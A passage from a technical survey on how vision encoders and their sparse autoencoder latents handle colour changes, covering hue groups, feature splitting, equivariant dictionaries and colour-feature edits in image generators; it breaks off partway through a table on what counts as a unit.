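DINOv2's training uses colour jitter and random greyscale, though with a different formula for comparing the outputs. CLIP's original training used only random crops, and the standard recipe for masked autoencoders uses crops and flips but no colour changes. In DINOv2's public code, the jitter shifts the hue by at most 36°, enough to turn red into orange but not into blue. Any tolerance for larger hue changes that the model learns in training has to come mainly from the greyscale views. The loss applies to the final output, so earlier layers can retain colour information.

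This may be why DINOv2 had relatively few colour-selective neurons in Bianco's count, but the comparison can't establish that, because DINOv2 and the label-trained transformers also differ in their data and in what they learn to predict. A direct test would be to train the same encoder with and without colour changes, then fit an SAE to each.

The experiment by Kihara and colleagues comes closer to that. They trained a second copy of their network partly to imitate a teacher network, which had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness but no colour. The second network's loss was

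L = (1 − a) L_labels + a T² L_teacher,

with a = 0.2 and T = 3, where T softens the predictions before the comparison. Its accuracy was 69.7 per cent on colour photographs and 64.6 per cent in greyscale, a drop of 5.1 points instead of 11.5. Changing what the network learned from thus more than halved the cost of losing colour, though it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 4 points. Missing colour was not the only difference, since event cameras also record edges more reliably than textures.

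### The same tissue in different colours

In pathology, the same object often appears in different colours. Laboratories usually stain thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei bluish purple, and eosin, which turns much of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the laboratory and on the scanner that digitises the slide. Scanning one slide on two machines changes the colours while keeping the same tissue in the same place, although the scans can also differ in sharpness and compression.

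Two datasets provide many such pairs. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 regions of tissue, each scanned on five scanners. PLISM covers 46 types of human tissue with 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. Its images from different scanners show the same slice. A slice can take only one stain, so images with different stains show neighbouring slices, which have similar structure but not exactly the same cells.

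*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses PLISM to test seven pathology encoders. The task is to match the vector for a small piece of tissue to the same piece among 256 candidates from another scanner or stain. The closest vector was the right one for 75 to 98 per cent of pieces across scanners and 56 to 83 per cent across stains. Training the encoders to give matching pieces similar vectors raised these figures to over 99 per cent across scanners and 88 to 93 per cent across stains, on combinations that included scanners or stains left out of the training. This test is less strict than a test of invariance, because a vector can change a lot and still be the closest of 256.

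How much colour an encoder keeps also depends on the layer. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the encoder H-Optimus-0 matched SCORPION's regions reliably across scanners only in its last few layers. After similar training, it reached a given accuracy about eight layers earlier. An SAE on a middle layer of the original encoder would probably contain more scanner-dependent latents than one on the last layer. Some encoders have such training from the start. Path Foundation's training, described in *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024), included steps to help it learn features that don't depend on the stain.

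It is also possible to simulate a new stain on an existing image. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, start from the light that each pixel absorbs, its optical density:

OD = −log(I / I₀) ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R.

I is the pixel's colour and I₀ is the brightness of the light source. The vectors s_H and s_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, i_H and i_E are their amounts, and the last term is whatever the two dyes don't explain. Changing the dye colours or scaling the amounts changes the image's staining but leaves the tissue in place. Unlike hue rotation, this produces only colours that a laboratory could plausibly obtain.

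The researchers tested 306 classifiers that predict a genetic property of bowel tumours, using slides from 738 patients. They scored each classifier by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap in AUC between a classifier's best and worst staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Since 300 of the classifiers used one of only three encoders, some of the differences between classifiers probably come from how they use the encoder's vectors.

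*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only study so far to test an SAE on matched scans. The researchers trained an SAE with 3,840 latents on vectors from a pathology encoder, using 8,141 samples of prostate tissue from two scanners. They averaged each latent over each sample and trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell the scanners apart. They classed the latents with the largest weights as scanner-specific.

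Witte and colleagues then set the scanner-specific latents to zero and trained another classifier on images from one scanner to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. This improved predictions under other scanning and preparation conditions. They conclude that the SAE partly separates information about the scanner from information about the tissue. The best number of latents to remove depended on whether the test images came from a condition seen in training.

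The classifier's weights don't reliably show which individual latents depend on the scanner. If two latents carry the same information about the scanner, the classifier may give most of the weight to one of them, and the other will look independent of the scanner. Because the images are paired, one could instead calculate each latent's retention rate from one scan to the other. Repeating this with simulated stains would show which scanner-dependent latents respond to colour and which respond to other differences, such as sharpness.

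## One colour range shared among many features

Latents for red, green and blue cars can together encode a car's colour, even though each fails a retention test on its own. Such groups are likely for hue, because hue varies continuously and an SAE has a limited number of latents to cover it.

### Four latents around the hue circle

Suppose four latents each cover a quarter of the hue circle, centred on red (0°), yellow-green (90°), cyan (180°) and violet (270°). A latent has activation 1 if a patch's hue falls in its quarter and 0 otherwise.

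| Hue of the patch | Red latent | Yellow-green latent | Cyan latent | Violet latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A 90° turn in hue replaces the active latent with the next one in the cycle, so each latent has a retention rate of zero. The Jaccard overlap between the latents active before and after the turn is also zero. The group is still equivariant to 90° turns, because each turn shifts the activations by one latent. The sum of the four activations is invariant, since it is 1 for every hue.

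If hues are spread evenly, a turn of 30° leaves each latent on for 67 per cent of the patches that activated it, and a turn of 60° for 33 per cent. A turn of 120° splits each quarter between two others. For example, it moves a hue of 0° into the yellow-green quarter but a hue of 30° into the cyan one. For this group, 90° turns in HSL are therefore a better test than channel permutations.

Real latents probably have overlapping ranges. Let latent i have its centre at hue h_i and the activation

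z_i = max(0, cos(h − h_i)).

At a hue of 30°, the red latent has activation 0.87 and the yellow-green latent 0.5. After the hue is rotated by 90°, red is off, yellow-green is at 0.87 and cyan is at 0.5. Yellow-green therefore stays active after this edit and red doesn't, though both respond to hue in the same way. For hue h, the activation differences z_red − z_cyan and z_yellow-green − z_violet equal cos h and sin h, so the four latents together give the exact hue.

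To find such groups in a real dictionary, one can extend the retention rate to pairs of latents:

C_ij = P(z_j(T(x)) > t | z_i(x) > t).

C_ij is how often latent j fires after the recolouring, given that latent i fired before it. C_ii is the ordinary retention rate of latent i. For the four quarter latents and a 90° turn, C_ii is 0 and the entry for the next latent round the circle is 1. With 24,576 latents, some pairs will match by chance, so a partner should fire well above its base rate on recoloured images, and do so again on new ones. Some latents may have no partner. For example, a dictionary with a latent for red strawberries may have none for blue strawberries, because few photographs show them.

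### Families of neurons for different hues

Individual neurons in InceptionV1 form groups like this. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons that detect the same pattern in different hues. One family responds to a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue, and such units occur up to the seventh or eighth layer. Each unit in the family receives positive weights from units for the same hue in the previous layer, negative weights from units for slightly different hues, and weights near zero from units for very different hues.

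The next layers can combine such a family into a colour-invariant feature. For example, a detector for horizontal lines receives positive weights from units that respond to a colour change across the line, whatever the two hues are. An SAE on an earlier layer might therefore have mostly colour-dependent latents for edges, while one on a later layer has colour-invariant latents for lines.

The examples don't show how common such families are, because Olah and colleagues chose units with especially clear connections for their diagrams. They also note that some families have missing members. In a family of latents, a missing member would look like the strawberry latent with no partner.

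### A hundred hues in vision-language models

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured how three models that answer questions about images arrange hues. They used synthetic images of single coloured shapes, in 100 hues evenly spaced around the colour wheel. For each hue c, they averaged the image tokens that the vision encoder passes to the language model, subtracted the average over everything, and scaled the result to length 1:

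v_c = (μ_c − μ_all) / ‖μ_c − μ_all‖.

The 100 vectors form an uneven closed loop, in which the hues that people call green lie close together. The similarity between two vectors falls as their hues move apart, up to a difference of about 90°. At larger differences, it reaches a minimum and then partly rises. The three models have very similar arrangements, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between their tables of similarities. Savietto and colleagues suggest that colour words in the language model pull the greens together, but leave open whether the language model is the cause.

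In a recolouring test, the uneven spacing may make a latent for green look more tolerant of colour changes than a latent for orange, because a 30° turn within green moves the vector less than a 30° turn elsewhere. It would be better to report retention separately for each starting hue than to average over the colour wheel.

Savietto and colleagues also made vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. Pairs that shared a colour or a shape were more similar than pairs that shared neither, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. This suggests that colour and shape contribute largely separately to the vector, which would let an SAE use separate latents for them. The result doesn't show that an SAE does this, because the vectors are averages over images, not SAE latents, and the sparsity penalty may still favour a single latent for red squares.

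### Capture, shattering and dilution

A loop of hues is an example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface inside the encoder's much larger vector space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one. In the tidiest, which they call capture, a small fixed set S of latents rebuilds every point x on the manifold to within an error ε:

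‖x − Σ_{i in S} z_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε.

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. The number of latents in the set must be at most the dimension of the flat space containing the manifold, which is two for a circle.

A retention test can miss capture. Suppose two latents represent hue with activations 2 + cos h and 2 + sin h. Both are always between 1 and 3, so they stay on at every hue and have retention rates of 100 per cent. By retention they look colour-invariant, although the pair encodes the hue exactly. Relative changes in activation show the dependence on hue, since a turn from 0° to 90° changes the activations from (3, 2) to (2, 3), or by −33 and +50 per cent.

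In shattering, different latents cover separate parts of the manifold, such as the four quarters of the hue circle. In dilution, neighbouring points share some active latents, but no small group of latents accounts for the whole manifold.

| Representation | Active latents as the hue changes | Likely retention after a hue turn |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few, at different strengths | High |
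| Shattering | A different latent for each range | Low |
| Dilution | Many, with partly overlapping ranges | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied k, the number of active latents. The SAEs captured the manifolds best near k = 4. At lower k the manifolds shattered, and at much higher k they became diluted.

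They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and found dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired for years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. Colours lay on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. These colours came from text, so the result is only indirect evidence about SAEs on images, but it makes dilution a reasonable first guess for hue in a vision encoder.

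Dilution would also complicate labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same research, gives the example of a temperature manifold with one latent for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Each label is accurate for its own range but omits the scale they share. A latent labelled "orange" could likewise be one of a group of latents that together represent hue.

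To find the groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each latent was on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

In this formula, h_i is a number that accounts for how often latent i fires, not a hue. J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. In a test on colours, days of the week and temperatures, with three latents for each, J separated the three groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' decoder directions did not. Searching among latents with similar directions may therefore miss a red latent's partners.

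Negative values of J are also ambiguous, since latents for fur and sky may exclude each other on a patch just as latents for red and green may. The table of C_ij values is easier to interpret because the researcher knows that only the colours have changed.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different random starts. One SAE might divide the hue circle into quarters centred on 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another into quarters centred on 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Few of their latents would match closely, but the two SAEs would represent hue equally well.

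### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can lower retention rates without any change in the encoder. If N latents divide the hue circle evenly with sharp borders, a 30° hue rotation keeps each one active on 67 per cent of its patches when N = 4, 33 per cent when N = 8 and none when N = 12.

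Splitting latents by colour can greatly reduce the share that are colour-invariant. Suppose a small dictionary has 100 object latents, all colour-invariant. A larger dictionary keeps 80 of them and splits each of the other 20 into four latents for different colours, such as "red car" and "blue car". The larger dictionary has 80 invariant latents and 80 conjunctive ones, so the invariant share is 50 per cent rather than 100.

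Sparsity also favours conjunctive latents, especially in a TopK SAE with a small k, because one "red car" latent uses fewer active places than separate "red" and "car" latents. The size of the dictionary limits how many conjunctive latents can form, since covering 50 objects in 8 colours takes 400 of them but only 58 separate latents. One would therefore expect the most conjunctive latents in a large dictionary with a small k. Raising k makes room for separate latents, but the results of Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it may also produce redundant ones.

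The "blue feathers", "yellow feathers" and "red feathers" latents that Stevens and colleagues found in CLIP may be a single feather feature split by colour. One could check whether a smaller dictionary on the same layer has a single latent for feathers, and whether that latent stays active when a blue jay in an image is recoloured red.

It also helps to score the suspected group as a whole. Among images on which at least one member fires before recolouring, the score is the share on which at least one member fires afterwards. If "red car" stops firing and "blue car" starts, the group passes. Large groups pass too easily. If 100 unrelated latents each fire independently on 1 per cent of images, at least one fires on 63 per cent. A random group with the same size and firing rates is the right baseline. Any published share of invariant latents should also come with the dictionary size and k,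 and preferably with results for more than one value of each.

### Different latents on neighbouring patches

An SAE can also divide one object among several latents in a single unedited image. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) shows that neighbouring patches of the same region often activate different latents, and that a latent's activation map can have holes inside the object it seems to detect.

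They trace this partly to the loss, which adds up a separate term for each patch. Let H hold the encoder's vectors for an image, one patch per row, and let Z hold the corresponding latents. If P shuffles the rows, then for a fixed decoder

L(PZ; PH) = L(Z; H).

Shuffling a photograph's patches doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole car door over one that covers scattered pieces of it. The arrangement of real patches does carry information, though. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

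Fragmentation is easy to mistake for a hue group. Suppose latent A is on for a patch of a red car door, and latent B replaces it when the door turns blue. B might be the blue counterpart of A, or it might be another car-door latent that was already on for nearby red patches. Checking the original image helps, because if B fires on other parts of the red door, it is not specific to blue. Scoring the latents over the whole car rather than patch by patch also makes this mistake less likely.

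Mencattini and colleagues propose an alternative, Spatial-SAE, which splits the latents for patch i into two parts:

z_i = s_i + r_i.

The smooth part s_i represents what the patch shares with its neighbours, and r_i represents local detail. Besides the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms, the loss contains

(μ/2) Σ w_ij (‖s_i − s_j‖² − ‖r_i − r_j‖²),

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and the weights w_ij and μ set the strength. A further penalty on the size of r_i stops the negative term from growing without limit. The loss now rewards smooth parts that agree between neighbours and local parts that differ.

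On DINOv2, each object class was scored by its best latent, relative to a linear probe for the same class. With TopK, this score rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A second measure, of how much more alike the latents are within a region than across its border, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. However, reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine detail.

They did not recolour any images, so it is unknown whether the smoother latents tolerate colour changes better. A colour test would also need to account for the encoder computing s_i from the neighbouring patches and not from patch i itself. For example, recolouring a distant traffic light that fits inside one patch can't directly change that patch's smooth latents, but it can change those of the surrounding patches.

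### Invariant latents and a matrix for the change

One can build a known transformation into the SAE instead of searching for groups after training. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) did this for image rotations and flips in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the latents to ignore the transformation and separately learned a matrix M that describes its effect on the encoder's vector.

Write v(x) for the encoder's vector for image x, T(x) for the transformed image, and E and D for the SAE's encoder and decoder. Erdogan and Lucic compare three losses. The first rebuilds the original vector from the transformed one:

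L_canonical = ‖v(x) − D(E(v(T(x))))‖².

The second reconstructs the original image's vector and penalises any difference between the two sets of latents:

L_latent = ‖v(x) − D(E(v(x)))‖² + λ‖E(v(x)) − E(v(T(x)))‖².

The third, L_output, replaces the penalty on the latents with one on the two reconstructions, λ‖D(E(v(x))) − D(E(v(T(x))))‖². The matrix has its own loss,

L_M = ‖v(T^p(x)) − M^p v(x)‖²,

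where p is the number of times the transformation is applied. With 90° rotations, M² should therefore describe a half turn and M⁴ should change nothing. To rebuild the vector of a rotated image, one decodes the invariant latents and multiplies the result by the right power of M.

In tests with simple shapes, M explained over 98 per cent of the variance in the vectors of images rotated in steps of 90°. This figure is less impressive for some encoders, because assuming that rotation changes nothing already explains much of the variance. The last column of the table gives the share of the remaining error that M removes, calculated from the other two columns.

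| Encoder and images | Variance explained with M | With no change assumed | Remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 99.3% | 17.6% | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 99.8% | 66.8% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 98.1% | 95.0% | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 94.2% | 90.8% | 37% |
| DINOv2-based transformer, blood cells | 88.3% | 77.7% | 48% |

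A single matrix describes rotation almost perfectly in the two small networks. In the three larger ones, which are closer to the encoders people usually study with SAEs, a single matrix leaves 38 to 63 per cent of the error.

Erdogan and Lucic trained probes on the SAEs to predict properties such as the type of galaxy or blood cell. Probes on equivariant SAEs were more accurate than those on ordinary ones in all of these settings. The equivariant SAEs had better reconstruction on the two small autoencoders but worse reconstruction on the vision transformer, the galaxies and the blood cells. On galaxies, L_latent gave the best reconstruction of the three losses but the least accurate probes, whereas on blood cells its probes were the most accurate. The results therefore support building in the symmetry but don't show which way of doing it is best.

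High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the original encoder has invariant features. The loss penalises changes in the latents, so their stability comes partly from the SAE's training. The number of invariant latents in such an SAE would be a poor guide to how common they are in one trained without this penalty.

### What a hue version would need

It is unclear whether anyone has trained an SAE of this kind for hue. Erdogan and Lucic tested only rotations and flips, although they name larger and continuous groups of transformations as future work. Some parts would be easier than for rotation because recolouring leaves every patch in place, so one can compare the same patch before and after. Three hue shifts of 120° restore the image exactly, so M³ should change nothing.

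The first check would be whether a single matrix, M, can describe a hue turn. If hues lay on an even circle in a plane, M could rotate that plane by 120° and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, including the parts for grey pixels and shape. A pure rotation can't fit the uneven loop that Savietto and colleagues found, because rotation preserves distances, and two greens 40° apart lie closer together on that loop than two other hues 40° apart. A general matrix might still fit, since it can stretch and shrink distances. The test is how much M improves on assuming no change, not how much total variance it explains.

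A harder problem is that many objects have no standard colour. A blue car in the training set could be a red car after a hue rotation of 240°, a green car after 120° or an unedited blue car. If all three are equally common, the reconstruction that minimises L_canonical is the average of the three originals. The actual colour of an unedited car would then end up in the reconstruction error. A blue banana, by contrast, is almost certainly an edited yellow one, so the SAE would learn to restore its usual colour. One possible remedy for objects like cars is to exempt part of the dictionary from the invariance loss, so that those latents can represent hue.

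A group crosscoder avoids the problem in a different way. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), also by Gorton, applies it to a middle layer of InceptionV1 with 32 rotations and reflections. The encoder sees only the vector v(x) of the original image,

f = ReLU(W_e v(x) + b_e),

but the decoder has to reconstruct the vectors of all the transformed copies. Each latent therefore has a separate decoder direction for every transformation. In a hue version, a latent for red cars could have one direction for the original red car, another for the same car after a turn of 120°, and so on. If a latent's directions are nearly identical for all turns, its contribution doesn't depend on hue. If the 120° direction of a red-car latent matches the original direction of a green-car latent, the two are probably partners.

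For 24,576 latents, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 hues, the crosscoder's decoder would need about 226 million weights, compared with about 590,000 for M. The crosscoder also never encodes the recoloured images, so it doesn't show whether a latent would fire on them.

A simpler approach is to add transformed copies of every direction to the dictionary. *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* (2023) explains that this is possible for a finite set of transformations. For hue, the copies of each decoder direction d could be Md and M²d. A continuous range of transformations would need infinitely many copies, so the hue circle has to be divided into steps.

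Researchers have built hue equivariance into vision networks themselves. In the colour-equivariant convolution of Lengyel and colleagues, a matrix R turns the hue of a pixel f. Because R is a rotation, the response of a filter w satisfies

(Rf) · w = f · (R⁻¹w).

Rotating an image's hue has the same effect as rotating the filter's hue in the opposite direction. The layer applies each filter at 0°, 120° and 240° and stores the three responses separately, so rotating the image's hue by 120° only shifts each response to the next position. Keeping just the largest response makes the result invariant to this rotation.

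Keeping only the largest response too soon can lose information about colour. In one of their experiments, networks had to name both the digit and the colour of coloured handwritten digits, with few training examples for many of the 30 combinations. The equivariant network was right 91 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 72 per cent. The version that kept only the largest response at the end was right 29 per cent of the time, because it could hardly tell the colours apart.

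On photographs of flowers, an ordinary network's average accuracy fell from 67 per cent on the original images to 13 per cent on images with rotated hues. The equivariant network dropped from 68 to 33 per cent. Training with random colour changes helped much more, raising accuracy on the rotated hues to 68 per cent for the ordinary network and 74 per cent for the equivariant one. The equivariant network's built-in hues are 120° apart, which leaves large gaps, and its accuracy peaked at the three angles it covers exactly. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) rotates the image's hue in HSL instead of rotating the filters, which allows steps such as 90° without clipping.

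Networks whose design fixes which responses are hue partners would be useful for checking the methods in this section, because the correct groups are known in advance. If an SAE trained on one of their layers does not produce groups that show up in the table of C_ij values, the SAE or the search is at fault. Failing to find hue groups in CLIP or DINOv2 would then be little evidence that those models lack them.

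## Changing an image's colour by editing features

The tests so far change an image's colour and record how the latents change. With an image generator, one can also change a latent and see how the image changes. If suppressing a latent for red turns a red apple green and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, the generator probably has a feature for colour that is separate from its features for apples.

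### Adding and removing a latent

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, using the prompt as a guide. Like a vision transformer, such a model holds a vector for each position in the image, so researchers can train SAEs on its layers. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, did this for four blocks of layers in a model called SDXL Turbo. To change latent i, they add its decoder direction d_i to the block's output x at chosen positions p:

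x′_p = x_p + α m_p d_i.

The mask m_p is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere. A positive strength α amplifies the latent and a negative one suppresses it. The rest of the model then produces an image from the altered vectors.

Surkov and colleagues also tested edits that combine many latents. For each edit, they generated two images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as an object's colour. They then transferred latents that were more active on the object in one image than in the other. In the 30 colour edits, more of the transferred latents came from up.0.1, a late block, than from any other block. That block also supplied the most latents for changes of material, background and style, so it isn't specific to colour. The count reflects how active the latents were, not how much each one changed the picture.

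A search for a single colour latent using the description "red car" may return a latent for cars instead. To isolate the colour, *D-Scope* (2026), which steers diffusion models with one SAE latent at a time, can compare the description with a reference such as "car" and look for latents that match the difference.

### A red apple turned green or blue

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) edited colour features in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that generates an image in four steps. They used transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's internal networks from that network's input. Transcoder features otherwise work much like SAE latents, in that they activate sparsely and each has a decoder direction. FLUX has separate tokens for the image and the prompt, and each kind has its own transcoders.

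In layer 10, the researchers found a colour-selective image feature that fires on red regions whatever the object. They then traced the earlier features that drive it. The main ones on the prompt's tokens were features for the word "red", for similar colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes.

They then edited colour features while generating "a red apple on a wooden table". Suppressing red mostly gave a green apple, and amplifying blue alone had no visible effect. Suppressing red and amplifying blue together gave a blue apple on three of five seeds, where a seed fixes the random noise that generation starts from. The test used only one prompt and very few seeds, and three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 95 per cent.

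Suppressing red makes the rest of the model fill in green, another common colour for apples. If the edit had only subtracted red from the picture, the apple might have turned grey.

Mazur and colleagues suggest that blue failed on its own because the word "red" in the prompt creates a strong signal that one has to suppress first. There may be a simpler reason. They edit a feature by multiplying its activation z_i by α, which changes the vector by

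(α − 1) z_i d_i.

If the blue features were off for a red apple, z_i was zero and multiplying it by 15 had no effect. Suppressing red may then have allowed the blue features to activate slightly, so that multiplying them did have an effect. Adding the blue direction directly, as Surkov and colleagues do, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### White stop signs and blue strawberries

A larger experiment used eight prompts for objects in an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate. FLUX often generates these objects in red anyway. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red image feature, either alone or together with three features from the prompt's tokens, and they used four methods to choose those three features. Each row of the table covers 240 images, 30 for each prompt, and one annotator labelled the images without knowing which edit had produced them.

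| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red, plus three more active than on a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red, plus three that often fire with it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red, plus three that drive it, found by tracing | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

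Suppressing the red feature alone raised the share of images with the requested colour by 20 percentage points and never destroyed the object. This is much better evidence for a separate colour feature than the apple example, although the label "destroyed" wouldn't cover a small change in shape.

Suppressing the three traced features as well worked more often, but it destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 images. The blue strawberry prompt accounted for 30 of these, failing on every seed, while the other seven prompts accounted for only about three in 210 images. Mazur and colleagues conclude that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the features that associate the two removes the fruit. Alternatively, the edit may have been too strong. It multiplied activations by −80, although they are never negative in normal operation, and a gentler edit might have preserved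 the strawberry.

The evidence that the choice of features matters is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference in success between the last two rows is not statistically significant. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant either. In another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, suppressing features found by tracing destroyed a third of the objects in cases where the unedited model had used the wrong colour.

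Colour edits can also affect the wrong part of the picture. In a test with prompts such as "a red apple and a blue cup", Mazur and colleagues amplified red features that contributed weakly to the blue object. That object turned red in 25 per cent of images, but in 62.5 per cent the surroundings turned red instead. They had applied the edit at every position, so using a mask to limit it to the cup might have helped.

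### Colour that is easy to read but hard to change

Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, studied Janus-Pro, which generates an image as 576 tokens, row by row, instead of using diffusion. Each token depends on the earlier ones. A linear probe on the image tokens' vectors identified the object's colour with 67.1 per cent accuracy, where chance is 10 per cent. A probe on an SAE's activations reached 66.3 per cent, so the SAE kept nearly all the colour information that a linear probe can use.

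Huang identified 148 of the SAE's 256 latents (58 per cent) as colour features, which together covered ten colours. We shouldn't expect a similar share in a dictionary of 24,576 latents, because Huang's SAE has fewer latents than its input has dimensions, and each colour feature fires on at least 10 per cent of the examples. The roughly 15 features per colour might differ in shade, or some might respond to red cars and others to red cups. An object test would distinguish between these explanations.

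Huang tried to change colours by adding a direction taken from a probe, not by editing SAE latents. For example, when the prompt asked for a blue car, Huang added the direction for red. Adding the colour direction only at the start of the token sequence changed the colour in 26.7 per cent of trials, about as often as adding a random direction did. Adding the colour direction throughout the sequence changed the colour in almost every trial.

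To find where in the sequence colour is determined, Huang copied vectors from one run into another, such as from "a red car" into "a blue car". Copying the first 11 tokens changed the colour in 2 of 24 pairs, and copying all of them changed it in 23. When the runs differed in size instead of colour, copying all the tokens changed the colour in 5. The middle of the sequence, where the model draws most of the object, had more effect on colour than the beginning. In one example, copying only the early tokens tinted the background but left the object in its original colour.

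These experiments locate the colour information, but they don't show that one can change colour alone. Copying every token can also transfer the other car's shape and background, and in a second generator, LlamaGen-XL, it reproduced the other image exactly.

An edit to the right feature can still fail if it is applied at the wrong position or step. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed prompt features for "cat" in the first two steps in FLUX, the cat disappeared from 72 per cent of images. Suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. One should therefore try a latent at several steps and positions before concluding that it has no effect on colour.

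### Scoring colour and structure separately

Surkov and colleagues scored an edit by how much the image changed overall and how well the result matched the new prompt. The overall change rises whether an apple changes colour or becomes a pear, so it can't show that an edit affected only colour.

Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, use two scores instead. They study variational autoencoders (VAEs), which text-to-image models use to compress an image into a small grid of numbers and to turn such a grid back into pixels. Each grid position holds between 4 and 32 numbers, called channels, in the models they tested. These channels are not SAE latents, but one can edit them in a similar way. Santamaria and colleagues added a constant δ to one channel c at every position,

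z_c → z_c + δ,

and decoded the result. They measured the change in colour with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look. For structure, they converted both images to greyscale and compared them with MS-SSIM, which is 1 if the patterns of light and dark are identical. They left out its brightness term, so that an intended change in brightness would not count as damage.

As δ grew, the colour score rose steadily, while the structure score stayed near 1 at first and then fell. Small offsets changed only the colour, and larger ones also altered edges and textures. Because the damage depends on the strength of the edit, it is a good idea to test several strengths before attributing the damage to the feature itself.

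Colour and shape information share channels. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) found in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* that hue lay mostly in channels 3 and 4 of a four-channel VAE. When they encoded grey shapes and decoded them with one channel at a time, channel 3 recovered almost none of the structure, but channel 4 recovered about 56 per cent of what all four channels recovered together. Changing hue through channel 4 is therefore likely to disturb shape. Colour can still have a simple arrangement across several channels. According to *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026), colour in the VAE of FLUX.1 dev occupies three dimensions that correspond closely to hue, saturation and lightness.

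The same two scores would suit edits to SAE latents, but the structure score would need a baseline. A red car usually gets darker when it turns blue, so even a perfect edit can lower that score slightly. One could recolour the car's pixels directly to the same blue and use that image's score as the baseline. Scoring the car and the background separately would also show whether the blue had spread to the background.

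### Colour edits and object latents

An edit that changes only an object's colour is evidence that the generator has a separate feature for colour, but its object latents may still depend on colour. For example, a generator might have a latent for red in an early layer and latents for "red apple" and "green apple" in a later one. Suppressing red could switch "red apple" off and "green apple" on. The image would show the same apple in a new colour, although neither apple latent is colour-invariant. Checking for this would require recording the later latents with and without the edit.

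The result is even harder to apply to an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. A generator has to give every pixel a colour, so it must keep colour information until the end, whereas an encoder can discard some of it. The red feature in FLUX therefore doesn't show that CLIP has a similar latent, nor is it evidence that a CLIP latent for apples would stay active for a green apple.

The edited pictures could still serve as test images for an encoder. Generating an apple twice from the same seed, once with the red feature suppressed, gives a red apple and a green one, possibly in nearly the same scene. One could use the structure score to discard pairs in which the shape changed, then run the rest through CLIP and its SAE and measure how often the apple latent stays active.

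## Whether colour-dependent features can be units of a vision model

Suppose a CLIP latent labelled "car" fires on red, white and grey cars but not on blue ones. Whether it still counts as a meaningful unit for explaining the encoder depends on which of three meanings "unit" has.

### Three meanings of "unit"

A latent may be a unit because it matches a concept that people can name, because the model uses it (so that changing its activation changes the model's output in a specific way), or because any good dictionary for the same encoder would contain it.

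| Meaning | Direct test | What recolouring adds |
|---|---|---|
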